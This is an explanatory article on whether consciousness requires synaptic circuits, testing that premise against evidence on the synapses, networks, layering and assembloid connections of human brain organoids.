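# Does consciousness require synaptic circuits, and what does the incomplete wiring of brain organoids imply?

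## What is being asked, and what are synapses, circuits and organoids?

A brain organoid is a piece of human neural tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow in the laboratory from stem cells. Its neurons fire, and they resemble the neurons of a developing brain closely enough that biologists use organoids to study brain growth and disease. The resemblance also raises the question of whether such tissue could be conscious. "Conscious" here means having experience of any kind, so that there is something it is like to be the system in question. It does not mean intelligent, awake or self-aware. One argument for a negative answer goes like this:

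1. Consciousness requires synaptic circuits: neurons joined by working synapses, so that the activity of some changes the activity of others.
2. Brain organoids do not form synaptic circuits.
3. So brain organoids are not conscious.

The argument has the valid form "if C then S; not S; so not C". Its conclusion is therefore true if both premises are true and "circuit" means the same in both. If the word means something simple in the first premise and something elaborate in the second, both premises can be true and the conclusion still does not follow.

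The closest published version of this argument is by two bioethicists, Koplin and Savulescu (2020). They wrote in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that organoids had until then "failed to form even basic synaptic circuits", and that anything without such circuits probably could not be conscious. The "probably" weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises, so someone who is 90% sure of both premises individually should be at least 80% sure that organoids are not conscious.

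Koplin and Savulescu based the claim on one earlier article, *Cerebral organoids* by Lavazza and Massimini (2018), whose wording was more careful. Lavazza and Massimini wrote that nobody had yet shown elementary synaptic circuits to form. Their example was a circuit in which relay cells in the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain that passes on sensory signals, excite neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. A footnote thanks a reviewer for the remark. By 2020 the example was gone, and "not shown to form" had become "failed to form". The 2018 article also cites experiments that found synaptic connections between neurons in organoids, so Lavazza and Massimini cannot have meant that organoids lack synapses. They meant something larger than a single synapse.

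### How a synapse passes a signal

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, a figure that Farkas (2026), in *Unprecedented*, repeats, and over a hundred trillion synapses according to *Synaptic Vesicle Recycling at the Developing Presynapse*. That makes more than a thousand synapses per neuron on average. Most of them are chemical. Physiologists discovered many of their general features at the junction between motor nerve and muscle, and *Synapses and Neurotransmitter Receptors* and Stony Brook University's *Sequence of Events During Synaptic Transmission* give essentially the same order of events:

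1. An action potential, or spike (a large, brief change in voltage), travels down the sending neuron's output fibre, the axon, and reaches its end.
2. The change in voltage opens channels in the membrane there, and calcium ions flow in.
3. The calcium causes vesicles, tiny sacs full of a chemical transmitter, to fuse with the cell's outer membrane and spill their contents into the gap between the two cells.
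4. The transmitter diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron.
5. The receptors cause ion channels to open or close, which pushes the receiving neuron's voltage towards firing (excitation) or away from it (inhibition).

If enough excitation arrives at about the same time, the receiving neuron fires its own spike, and the sequence repeats at its synapses.

The fusion in step 3 is mechanical. *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* describes how a protein on the vesicle and two on the cell membrane wind together into a four-stranded bundle, which pulls the two membranes into contact. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* puts the distance across the gap, from release site to receptor, at tens of nanometres. Crossing it takes about 0.5 to 5 milliseconds, according to Macmillan's *Gap Junctions Allow Direct Communication Between Neurons and Between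 Glia*. Transmission at a chemical synapse is probabilistic, because a spike sometimes arrives without releasing any transmitter.

An electrical synapse does without the transmitter. Channels called gap junctions run straight from the inside of one neuron to the inside of the other, and ions flow through them. *Function and Plasticity of Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain* describes the current with Ohm's law:

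$$I_J = \frac{V_1 - V_2}{R_J}$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the voltages of the two neurons and $R_J$ is the resistance of the junction. If the voltage difference changes sign, the current changes direction, so electrical synapses usually work both ways. Chemical synapses mostly work one way. Electrical synapses are also faster and more reliable, and, as *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex* points out, they relay signals of any size without a spike. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Electrical Synapses*, say they are a distinct minority but occur in every nervous system. Here, as is normal, "synapse" on its own means a chemical synapse.

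### Chains and loops

Synapses can join the same three neurons in very different ways:

```
Feedforward chain:    A ---> B ---> C

Recurrent loop:       A ---> B ---> C
                      ^             |
                      |_____________|
```

In the chain, a spike in neuron A can make B fire, and B can then make C fire. Crossing the two synapses takes between 1 and 10 milliseconds, plus the time each neuron needs to respond. The chain is then silent until A fires again, because activity in C does not affect A.

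The loop adds one synapse, from C back to A. This connection is recurrent, meaning that it carries signals from a later neuron back to an earlier one. A's activity now depends partly on its own activity a few milliseconds before. If C excites A strongly enough, activity can keep circulating after the outside input stops, whereas inhibition from C damps A's activity.

The distinction applies to networks of any size. A network is feedforward if its neurons can be numbered so that every connection runs from a lower number to a higher one. If no such numbering exists, the network contains a loop. Only the direction of the connections matters, so a loop can run between neighbouring cells in a tiny piece of tissue or between regions at opposite ends of a brain. Even two neurons joined by an ordinary two-way electrical synapse form a loop. Several theories of consciousness require feedback, and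 their implications for organoids depend a good deal on which kind of loop they require.

### Five levels of circuit structure

"Circuit" can cover anything from a pair of connected cells to a whole nervous system in a moving body. A scale of five levels keeps the uses apart:

1. Synaptic contacts. Individual neurons have working synapses on one another. In a brain, one cortical neuron's axon ends on an input branch of its neighbour.
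2. An active local network. Enough neurons share synapses for activity to spread among them. In a brain, a patch of immature fetal cortex fires in shared bursts before its layers are complete.
3. A patterned local circuit, with layers and with excitation and inhibition in balance. The example is the upper layers of the human cortex, where Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, locates an intricate microcircuitry that carries out much of the cortex's computation.
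4. Loops between regions. The thalamus sends sensory signals to the cortex, and the cortex sends signals back.
5. A loop through a body or environment. Kosik's example is the fetus, whose gut sends signals to its brain and whose movements act on its surroundings and so change what it senses.

The levels do not always build on one another. A flat sheet of cultured neurons connected to a video game by electrodes has a loop of the fifth kind but no cortical layers. A tissue's level also does not determine what the tissue does. Kosik notes that a map of connections is not enough to predict how a neural circuit will behave, because the same wiring can support different patterns of activity.

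Where the argument can go wrong depends on which level of the scale "circuit" refers to. If it means level 2, the first premise is fairly modest, and many people who disagree about consciousness could accept it. But the second premise is hard to defend, because organoids do form active local networks, and Lavazza and Massimini themselves quote a finding to that effect. If "circuit" means level 4, the second premise seems much more plausible, at least for a single organoid. But the first premise then becomes the claim that nothing can be conscious without loops between brain regions, which needs a theory of consciousness to support it.

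Lavazza and Massimini's example falls just short of level 4 because relay cells exciting the cortex are a one-way link between regions, without the return path. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* states a similar argument more openly as a conditional. If consciousness needs a "broad neural network", then organoids that copy a single region are unlikely to have it. This version is hard to fault because its assumption is explicit, but it can't reassure people who doubt that assumption, as some do. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* calls it premature to dismiss the possibility on grounds such as limited structural complexity.

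### What "necessary" can mean

The first premise has a second ambiguity, in the word "requires".

The claim that consciousness requires synaptic circuits could mean that they are part of what consciousness is, just as having three sides is part of what a triangle is. Nothing could then be conscious without them, even in a universe with different physics. Defending this claim requires an account of what consciousness is, and the obvious accounts do not mention synapses. An interview about organoids in Undark (2025) describes two such accounts. On the first, consciousness is essentially certain patterns of brain activity, so an organoid that reproduced the patterns would be conscious, and synapses would matter only as a means of producing them. On the second, the conscious thing is the human being who has the brain, so an organoid could never be conscious, even with perfect wiring, because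 it is only a part.

On a weaker reading, the requirement comes from the laws of nature. The concept of a heat engine doesn't imply waste heat, for example, but the laws of thermodynamics make it unavoidable. Synaptic circuits would be necessary in this sense if no other physical process could do their job. Their precision in time and space makes this reasonable to suspect, but it doesn't rule out other processes.

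*The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) makes a parallel point about bodies. Some philosophers hold that the physical basis of consciousness can extend beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne observe that this would count against consciousness in an organoid in a dish only if one could show that the basis *must* extend that far. Similarly, evidence that human consciousness depends on synapses doesn't establish, without further argument, that all possible forms of consciousness do.

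Or synaptic circuits might be required only for the brain to develop, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until the keystone is in. Signals passing through synapses help to shape a developing brain. Lavazza and Massimini mention the common view that neural networks do not mature without input and output, as do Koplin and Savulescu. If this is all that "requires" means, the argument as stated fails. An organoid without circuits would be unlikely to develop into something conscious, but tissue that reached the right structure by another route could still be conscious.

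On any of these readings, a condition can be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, so a necessary condition can only be used to rule consciousness out. The knee-jerk reflex runs through a synaptic circuit in the spinal cord, and few people think that the reflex arc has experiences of its own. If organoids turn out to have the circuits, the argument against their being conscious fails, but that alone is not evidence that they are conscious. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on either necessary or sufficient conditions for consciousness.

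### How researchers grow an organoid

To grow a brain organoid, researchers can start with a few skin or blood cells from anyone. They reprogram these into pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any cell type, and let them gather into a ball. They change the culture conditions so that the ball becomes the kind of tissue from which an embryo's nervous system develops. In one widely used method, they embed it in a gel of proteins from mouse tumours and keep it moving in a spinning vessel so that nutrients reach more of the cells. The cells divide, specialise and arrange themselves with little further help. Within one or two months the tissue can contain early forms of cortex and retina, and laboratories can keep it alive for more than a year.

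Scientists made the first brain-like tissue from human stem cells in 2008, according to *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, and the name "organoid" followed in 2013. Size has remained a problem because organoids normally have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surface. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (2026) describes pea-sized tissue whose inner cells wither and leave a dead core, and lists immaturity and inconsistency as the other main limitations. Researchers can now also include microglia (the brain's immune cells), astrocytes (support cells) and interneurons. The interneurons matter most for wiring because they supply much of the inhibition that a circuit at level 3 needs.

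Organoids vary too much for a single neuron count, but their size allows a rough estimate. Lavazza and Massimini mention organoids of about 4 millimetres. A ball of that diameter has a volume of about 34 cubic millimetres, compared with roughly 1.3 million for a three-pound brain. At the brain's average neuron density, it would hold about two million neurons, or one for every 40,000 in a human brain. The true number could be lower, because the core is dead and some cells have not yet become neurons, or higher, because young cells pack tightly.

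Croxford and Bayne distinguish three kinds of organoid. Researchers make a guided (or "regionalised") organoid by adding chemical signals that steer stem cells towards one part of the brain, such as the forebrain, the hippocampus or the thalamus. The results are fairly repeatable and correspondingly simple. Researchers grow an unguided organoid in a medium that supports growth, without these steering signals. Several regions then form in one piece of tissue, but cell types appear in random places and proportions, and a region may form twice or not at all. Researchers make an assembloid by fusing separately grown organoids, or by fusing an organoid with other specialised cells.

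The type of organoid matters to the second premise. A guided cortical organoid contains no thalamus, so it cannot contain relay cells that project from thalamus to cortex, however many working synapses it forms. In that case, the circuit that Lavazza and Massimini found missing is absent because of the protocol used to grow the organoid. Researchers can change the protocol, and they have since fused thalamic organoids with cortical ones to connect the two.

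## Do single brain organoids form circuits?

The claim that organoids fail to form circuits usually concerns single organoids, and its best-known source is a 2020 study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). UCSF's *Not ‘Brains in a Dish’* (2020), a press release on the study, describes organoids as failing to reproduce basic features of brain organisation, let alone complex circuitry. In it Arnold Kriegstein, whose laboratory did the work, says that organoids lack the "regional circuit organization" of normal human brains. Readers could easily conclude from these statements that the researchers had looked for circuits and found none.

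Bhaduri, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Cell Stress in Cortical Organoids Impairs Molecular Subtype Specification*, compared gene activity in individual cells from developing brains and from organoids. They used single-cell RNA sequencing, which separates a tissue into single cells and counts the RNA copies of active genes in each one. The 189,409 brain cells came from five individuals at 6 to 22 weeks of gestation. The 235,121 organoid cells came from 37 organoids, grown by three protocols from four stem cell lines and harvested at 3 to 24 weeks. The researchers also checked their results against published data on another 276,054 organoid cells, some from organoids as old as a year.

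The organoids contained the broad classes of cell but lacked most of the finer subtypes. The gene SATB2, which marks neurons of the cortex's upper layers, was active in 32.5% of the fetal cells and 2.0% of the organoid cells. Kosik locates much of the cortex's computation in these layers. A marker of inhibitory interneurons was found in 17.1% of the fetal cells and 3.5% of the organoid cells. Individual organoid neurons had the gene signature of a specific cortical area, such as the prefrontal or visual cortex, but neurons with different signatures were mixed together instead of forming separate areas.

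Some of the shortfall in upper-layer neurons is probably due to age, because the cortex produces these neurons late and some organoids in the sample were only three or five weeks old. But age can't explain all of it, since the older published organoids also lacked distinct subtypes.

Bhaduri and colleagues traced part of the problem to the culture conditions. Organoid cells had unusually active genes for breaking down sugar and for coping with stress in the endoplasmic reticulum, where cells fold many of their new proteins. To test this, the researchers moved cells into and out of organoids. Fetal cells that spent two and a half weeks inside organoids became stressed and lost much of their subtype identity. Organoid cells injected into the brains of four-day-old mice became less stressed within five weeks and matched the fetal subtypes better.

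This is good evidence that the organoids of 2020 lacked parts that a layered cortical circuit needs, but no evidence that they lacked synapses or active networks. Sequencing begins by pulling the cells apart, which destroys the wiring, and the study includes no synapse counts or recordings of firing.

Later work has also qualified the finding about cell types. *Gruffi*, a paper on software for removing stressed cells from organoid data, argues that stress damages one group of cells and leaves the rest largely intact. In its comparison with fetal cortex, most organoid cell types matched their fetal counterparts best, while stressed neurons resembled only stressed progenitors. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the *Gruffi* result concerns major types such as excitatory neurons and interneurons, and Bhaduri and colleagues also found the broad classes. Their criticism concerned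 subtypes. The better counter-evidence on subtypes comes from a review, *Cortical Organoids to Model Microcephaly*, which describes sliced organoids that produced the full range of cortical neuron types over a year in culture.

### Do the neurons have working synapses?

A common way to count synapses is to stain the proteins on either side of them. In *Human adherent cortical organoids in a multi-well format* (2026), van der Kroeg, Bansal and colleagues did this in organoids that grow attached to the bottom of a small well and form discs about 3 millimetres wide and 0.2 millimetres thick. They stained synapsin, a protein on the vesicles of the sending neuron, along with HOMER1, which sits on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and gephyrin, its counterpart at inhibitory synapses. They counted a synapse wherever a synapsin spot overlapped a HOMER1 or gephyrin spot.

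They found 10.9 excitatory and 5.0 inhibitory synapses per 100 square micrometres of stained dendrite (a neuron's input branches), a ratio of about two to one. Of the synapsin spots, 51.5% overlapped HOMER1 and 21.1% overlapped gephyrin. If no spot overlapped both proteins, roughly a quarter overlapped neither.

Overlapping markers show that presynaptic and postsynaptic proteins are in nearly the same place, but not that they belong to the same synapse. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects much less than 200 nanometres apart, and the gap at a synapse is much narrower than that, so an axon terminal that is only near a dendrite can look connected to it. Staining also can't show whether a spike in one cell affects the other.

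Electron microscopy shows that single brain organoids can form synapses. Quadrato, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Cell diversity and network dynamics in photosensitive human brain organoids*, cut part of an eight-month-old organoid into slices 40 nanometres thick, photographed them and traced the fibres from slice to slice. They found 129 synapses in a block of about 16 by 16 by 5.4 micrometres, not much larger than the body of a single neuron. That is 0.088 synapses per cubic micrometre, which they placed approximately in the range of human fetal cortex. The density is less certain than the presence of many synapses, because it comes from one block of one organoid.

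The second doubt, whether the synapses work, has to be tested in living cells. In *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*, Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) attached fine glass electrodes to neurons in six-month-old organoids and recorded small inward currents of the kind that transmitter from another neuron produces. Drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, stopped these currents completely, so the neurons were receiving chemical signals through working excitatory synapses. Together with the electron microscopy, these recordings show that organoids form synaptic contacts, which is level 1 of the scale.

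### How spikes reveal a connection

To reach level 2, an active local network, an organoid needs working synapses and activity that spreads through them. Researchers can't follow every fibre in a living organoid, so they infer connections from the timing of spikes.

Suppose that neuron A excites neuron B. B will then fire a few milliseconds after A more often than chance predicts. To test for this, one takes every pair of spikes, one from each neuron, and counts how often each delay occurs. With spike times $a_i$ for A and $b_j$ for B, and delays sorted into bins half a millisecond wide, the count is

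$$C(\tau) = \#\{(i,j) : \tau \le b_j - a_i < \tau + 0.5 \text{ ms}\}$$

Quadrato and colleagues looked for a peak at delays under 5 milliseconds. They smoothed the whole curve to estimate the count expected by chance, and accepted a peak only if it exceeded the 99.9th percentile of a Poisson distribution (the distribution of counts of independent random events) with that mean. If the expected count in a bin is 10 pairs, for example, the bin must contain at least 22. Each direction has ten such bins, so two unconnected neurons would still pass in a given direction about 1% of the time.

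A significant peak can also come from a shared input:

```
Direct connection:   A ---> B             B fires about 3 ms after A

Shared input:        C ---> A  (1 ms)
                     C ---> B  (4 ms)     B fires about 3 ms after A
```

If nobody has recorded neuron C, the two cases look alike. This is a serious problem for drawing an accurate wiring diagram, but it matters less for deciding whether there is a network, because a neuron that drives two others is already part of one. A more troubling possibility, which drugs can test, is that the neurons fire together for a reason unrelated to synapses.

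Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, used a different measure, the spike time tiling coefficient, because simple counts of coincidences depend on how fast the two neurons fire. It is

$$\text{STTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_A - T_B}{1 - P_A T_B} + \frac{P_B - T_A}{1 - P_B T_A}\right)$$

Here $P_A$ is the fraction of A's spikes that fall within a short window around a spike of B, and $T_B$ is the fraction of the recording that lies inside those windows. $P_B$ and $T_A$ are defined the same way with the neurons swapped. If A fires independently of B, $P_A$ is close to $T_B$ and the first term is close to zero. If every spike of each neuron falls within the window around a spike of the other, the coefficient is 1. Sharf and colleagues used a window of 20 milliseconds and kept pairs that scored at least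 0.35. They inferred the direction of each connection from which neuron usually fired first.

### Does activity spread through the tissue?

Quadrato and colleagues inserted silicon probes into whole organoids and detected spikes in six of the seven tested at eight months, but in none of the four tested at four months. From the six active organoids they isolated 32 units, each a set of spikes that appears to come from one neuron. The units fired at a median rate of 0.66 spikes per second. A drug that blocks one class of glutamate receptor cut the firing by 81%, so synaptic excitation was driving most of it. In three of the six organoids, the neurons fired in obvious bursts. Within the analysed bursts, neurons started firing in a reproducible order.

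Sharf and colleagues laid organoid slices half a millimetre thick on a chip with 26,400 electrodes and recorded from the 1,020 most active sites at once. One slice yielded 131 units. Across six organoids, the delay between correlated neurons averaged 4.7 milliseconds, about as long as a synaptic connection should take. Most connections were weak and a few were strong, a distribution that didn't fit a random network. When the researchers blocked the main receptors for both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, spiking fell by 72% on average. The slow voltage waves that reflect many neurons acting together disappeared after the researchers also blocked the channels that produce spikes.

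Sharf and colleagues used the same recordings to classify neurons by the direction of their connections. They subtracted each neuron's incoming connections from its outgoing ones and divided by the total. They called neurons with a result above 0.8 senders, those below −0.8 receivers and those in between brokers. Brokers, which both received signals and passed them on, made up 63% of the mapped neurons, while senders made up 15% and receivers 22%.

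Trujillo and colleagues followed organoids for ten months. At two months the whole network fired together about every 20 seconds and was otherwise nearly silent. From four months a second peak appeared 300 to 500 milliseconds after the start of each event, and by six months the events contained a rhythm of two to three cycles per second. The intervals between events then became more irregular, as the share of inhibitory neurons rose to about 15%. Blocking glutamate receptors abolished the synchronised events. Blocking a receptor for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, left the events in place but removed the rhythm inside them.

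Networks can also appear sooner than these dates suggest. In the adherent organoids of van der Kroeg and colleagues, a fluorescent calcium sensor showed 1.4 network-wide bursts a minute at day 61, and every recorded neuron took part to some degree. The silence that Quadrato and colleagues found at four months probably came from their protocol, or from probes that sampled only a few sites, rather than from the organoids' age.

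The second premise of the argument is therefore false on level 2. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, describe the activity as immature, simplified and not equivalent to fully developed brain circuits. They are judging the quality of a network, which assumes that one exists.

It is harder to say whether these networks contain loops. Brokers both receive and send signals, but so do the middle neurons of a one-way chain, so finding brokers doesn't prove that there are loops. Sharf and colleagues also left out the connections whose timing suggested signals in both directions, about 7% of the total, and these are the most likely short loops. The bursts are better evidence because they lasted several hundred milliseconds. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, so a one-way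 chain would need dozens of steps to keep a burst going. Some receptors stay open long enough to prolong a burst by themselves, but recurrent excitation is the more natural explanation. None of these recordings traces a closed loop from cell to cell.

### Are organoids like the brains of preterm infants?

In the most widely discussed result in this literature, Trujillo and colleagues compared recordings from organoids with those from premature babies. In very premature infants, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows quiet periods broken by short bursts. The organoid recordings looked similar.

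To measure the similarity, the researchers took 567 recordings from 39 preterm infants aged between 25 and 38 weeks, counting from the mother's last period. They chose 12 features that applied to both infants and organoids, most of them about the length and timing of bursts. They trained a regression model to predict an infant's age from these features, then applied it unchanged to the organoid data. Its predictions were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks, but for older ones the average predicted age roughly followed the time in culture. Its predictions showed no such trend for flat cultures of human neurons, mouse cultures or cultures of human fetal brain cells.

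The model estimates an age for anything that has the 12 features, so its estimates don't show that a nine-month organoid has the brain activity of a newborn. Similarly, a model trained to estimate children's ages from their heights might track the growth of saplings quite well, even though saplings don't resemble children in other respects.

The controls rule out the simplest version of this worry, since ordinary cultures don't pass the test. But the features are narrow. For instance, organoids and infants developed alike in the number of bursts per hour but differently in the typical length of a burst. An infant's bursts also come from a brain with a thalamus and a brainstem, connected to a body. They reach the electrodes through the skull, while an organoid sits directly on its electrodes. Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge the difference in recording and say explicitly that they do not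 claim organoids are functionally equivalent to a neonatal or adult cortex.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that the timing of bursts in isolated cortical tissue changes along a course partly similar to that in infants. Even if everyone agreed that the infants were conscious, it wouldn't show whether the tissue is, because two systems can burst on the same schedule and still differ in whatever matters for experience.

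### Sequences without experience

It is more informative to test whether the order of firing within bursts depends on how the tissue grew. Van der Molen, of Tal Sharf's laboratory at UC Santa Cruz, and colleagues found a mixture of rigid and flexible timing in the firing sequences of human organoids, mouse organoids and slices of cortex from newborn mice. They did not find it in cultures of cortical neurons that had been separated and left to reconnect on a flat surface.

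Dissociated cultures lack these sequences even though their neurons also form synapses and fire in bursts, so synapses and shared activity can't be sufficient to produce them. Something about how tissue assembles itself in three dimensions seems to matter. An organoid has never seen or touched anything, so it can't have learned the order from experience. Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that an architecture laid down during development constrains the sequences.

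This puts organoids somewhat above the bare minimum for level 2. The finding is about how a network organises its activity before input arrives. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes well beyond this when its headline continues "for understanding the world". A repeatable firing order isn't an instruction for anything until something uses it, and these organoids had no sensory input from which to understand the world.

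### What is missing from the local circuit

Level 3 asks for layers and for excitation and inhibition in balance. On both counts organoids have the beginnings of the structure.

The cortex forms its deep-layer neurons first, and later neurons migrate past them to form the upper layers. The adherent organoids of van der Kroeg and colleagues start in the same order. Within six to eight weeks, they have a rough separation between deep-layer and upper-layer neurons, although some neurons sit in the wrong zone and some carry the markers of both. Van der Kroeg and colleagues say that free-floating organoids can form more distinct layers. *From Brain Organoids to Networking Assembloids*, a review, describes a method of repeatedly slicing free-floating organoids that produces well-separated upper and deep layers. Even this layering is coarse compared with the six layers of a mature human cortex.

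Inhibition is present too. In the organoids of Trujillo and colleagues, inhibitory neurons appeared mainly after six months, whereas those of van der Kroeg and colleagues had about 10% inhibitory neurons after nine weeks. Inhibition also shapes the activity, since removing it with drugs destroyed the rhythm inside the bursts. According to *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization are crucial*, a review of these cells in organoids, fusing two organoids to bring in more interneurons produces complex rhythms that purely cortical organoids lack. This suggests that inhibition in a single organoid is often too weak or too uniform to produce such rhythms. The two-to-one ratio of synapses doesn't show whether excitation and inhibition are balanced, because balance depends on the strength and timing of the currents, which a synapse count doesn't measure.

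The incomplete wiring of organoids is usually attributed to their lack of blood vessels. Van der Kroeg and colleagues put the depth to which oxygen and nutrients can soak into tissue at 300 to 400 micrometres, and about half the volume of a ball 4 millimetres across lies deeper than that. This is probably why Sharf and colleagues found spiking concentrated in a ring near the edge of their slices.

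However, the lack of blood vessels explains the dead cores better than it explains the missing subtypes. Bhaduri and colleagues found stress in several parts of their organoids, not just the core, and some of the same stress genes were active in the stem cells before the organoids formed. Quadrato and colleagues reported that their organoids did not run short of oxygen over nine months. A blood supply would keep more neurons alive but might not produce the right types of neurons in the right places.

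Most protocols also leave out microglia, which remove synapses. This matters because more synapses don't always make a better circuit. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers put microglia from human fetuses into organoids. The microglia pruned excitatory synapses, and the network's activity became more synchronous. An organoid without microglia may have plenty of synapses but lack the selective pruning that happens in a developing brain.

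Organoids also receive little or no outside input. In a normal brain, signals from the thalamus probably help sharpen the differences between cortical areas. Bhaduri and colleagues were surprised to find that organoid neurons took on area identities without this input, so a neuron doesn't need the thalamus to acquire an identity, though the thalamus may be needed for neighbouring neurons to acquire the same one. Some unguided organoids grow light-sensitive cells like those of the retina. When Quadrato and colleagues shone green light on ten organoids, four had neurons that fired less afterwards, but they couldn't tell whether the light acted on those neurons directly or through a network. In either case, a change in firing rate after a flash is far from the patterned input that a cortex receives from an eye.

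The last problem, developmental timing, may be the hardest to fix. Some steps happen too early in organoids, so they need more than extra time in the incubator. Neurons reach the upper layers by climbing along the fibres of progenitor cells, which form a scaffold across the growing cortex. Bhaduri and colleagues saw a primitive scaffold in organoids at five weeks, but by week 15 it had dissolved and left a mixture of cell types. In the fetal cortex, the scaffold of outer progenitors that helps to build the upper layers expands mainly after week 15. *Limitations of human brain organoids to study neurodegenerative diseases* describes maturation in organoids as fast, inaccurate and uneven from cell to cell.

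The unevenness appears within single organoids. Bhaduri and colleagues could estimate the age of fetal tissue from the genes active in its progenitors. The same method failed in organoids, where cells at different stages of maturity were mixed together. If the scaffold is gone before the upper-layer neurons arrive, growing the organoid for more months presumably won't restore it.

With more time, neurons and their synapses can still mature, even in tissue whose overall plan is wrong. The organoids of Quadrato and colleagues were silent at four months and active at eight, and those of Trujillo and colleagues were still changing at ten months. *Cortical Organoids to Model Microcephaly* also mentions long-term cultures that acquired some features of the brain after birth. An organoid can therefore be more mature than a newborn's cortex in one respect and less mature than a mid-term fetus's in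 another. This complicates the argument about consciousness, because an organoid can't be placed at a single stage of development.

As for the two higher levels, *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* (Marei and Hasan, 2026) still lists restricted long-range connectivity among the main limitations of current organoids. A guided organoid has only one region, so it has nothing distant to connect to. The studies above don't show that the regions of unguided organoids exchange signals in a loop. An organoid alone in a dish also has no way to change its own input by acting on its surroundings.

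| Level | Evidence in single organoids | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Synaptic contacts | 129 synapses in one small block (Quadrato and colleagues); synaptic currents that glutamate blockers stop (Trujillo and colleagues) | Yes |
| 2. Active local network | Correlated spikes about 5 ms apart, and 72% less spiking with receptors blocked (Sharf and colleagues); network-wide bursts by day 61 (van der Kroeg and colleagues) | Yes |
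| 3. Patterned local circuit | Rough layers and some working inhibition, but few upper-layer neurons in the 2020 comparison (Bhaduri and colleagues) and disordered timing | In part, and it varies by protocol |
| 4. Loops between regions | One region in guided organoids; several in some unguided ones, with no demonstrated loop between them | Not shown |
| 5. Loop through a body or environment | Light changes firing in some organoids, but their activity doesn't change what they receive | No |

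## What changes when organoids are joined, trained or transplanted?

Researchers can give organoids loops between regions (level 4) or through a body or environment (level 5) by joining them to one another, wiring them to a computer or transplanting them into an animal.

### How researchers fuse organoids and check the wiring

Researchers usually fuse organoids into an assembloid by placing them side by side until they stick together. Over the following weeks, cells and axons cross from one to the other. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* describes one of the earliest assembloids, which combined organoids of the upper and lower forebrain. In a fetus, many inhibitory interneurons form in the lower forebrain and migrate into the cortex. The researchers who built the assembloid labeled these cells with a fluorescent marker and watched them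 move in short jumps into the cortical organoid, where they joined its circuits.

The same review describes a longer chain, in which researchers joined cortical tissue to tissue resembling the hindbrain and spinal cord, and added human skeletal muscle. Cortical neurons connected to spinal motor neurons, which connected to muscle fibres. In assembloids of this kind, stimulating the cortical part can make the muscle contract. But no sense organ sends signals about the contraction back to the cortical part, so there is no feedback loop through a body.

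A fluorescent label shows where an axon goes but not whether it has formed a synapse there. To find out, researchers often use a modified rabies virus. It infects a chosen group of neurons and crosses their synapses backwards, into the neurons that send them signals. It stops there because it lacks a gene it needs to spread further. If the chosen neurons are in the cortical part and the virus turns up in the thalamic part, thalamic neurons have synapses on cortical ones.

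Researchers test whether the connection works by stimulating one part and recording in the other. For example, they can give neurons in one organoid a light-sensitive channel, flash a light at them and look for responses in the other shortly afterwards. This tests only one direction, and evidence for a loop requires a response in the opposite direction too.

### A pain pathway in four parts

In April 2025, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University published an assembloid in *Nature* that reproduces the route of a pain signal from the skin to the brain. It has four organoids in a row:

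```
capsaicin
    |
    v
sensory neurons ---> spinal cord ---> thalamus ---> cortex
```

As Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times, the researchers exposed the sensory neurons to capsaicin, the molecule that makes chillies hot. Signals from the sensory organoid travelled along the chain, and neurons across all four organoids fired in synchrony. When the researchers grew the assembloid with a mutation that makes people highly sensitive to pain, the synchrony became stronger.

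These results show a signal travelling one way. The synchrony could arise without any return signal, because the parts of a one-way chain can fire together when the earlier ones drive the later ones. Demonstrating feedback would require stimulating the cortical organoid and finding a response in the thalamic one.

According to Zimmer, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun argues that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He would worry more about memory and continuity of experience, because a larger assembloid might remember pain signals and dread their return. A working pain pathway isn't enough for pain. Under general anaesthesia, a surgical incision still sends signals up the patient's spinal cord, but the patient normally feels nothing. Hyun's point about memory, however, applies better to dread than to pain itself, since a momentary pain could presumably hurt without being remembered.

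### Loops between thalamus and cortex

Lavazza and Massimini said in 2018 that nobody had yet shown a link from thalamus to cortex in organoids. Laboratories have since built one. *Diencephalic organoids*, a 2023 review, describes the first assembloid with this link. Much as in a developing brain, the thalamic axons grew preferentially into areas resembling the cortical plate, where newborn cortical neurons settle. After fusion, the thalamic neurons showed synchronised activity.

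A later experiment gives better evidence that the link works. Researchers grew thalamocortical assembloids with an overactive variant of a calcium channel that is especially common in the thalamus, and neurons in both parts fired in excessive synchrony. *Recreating the human brain*, a review from March 2026, presents this as a test of whether the pathway functions, because a change in thalamic activity should show up in the cortex if the two are connected. The evidence would be stronger if only the thalamic part had carried the variant.

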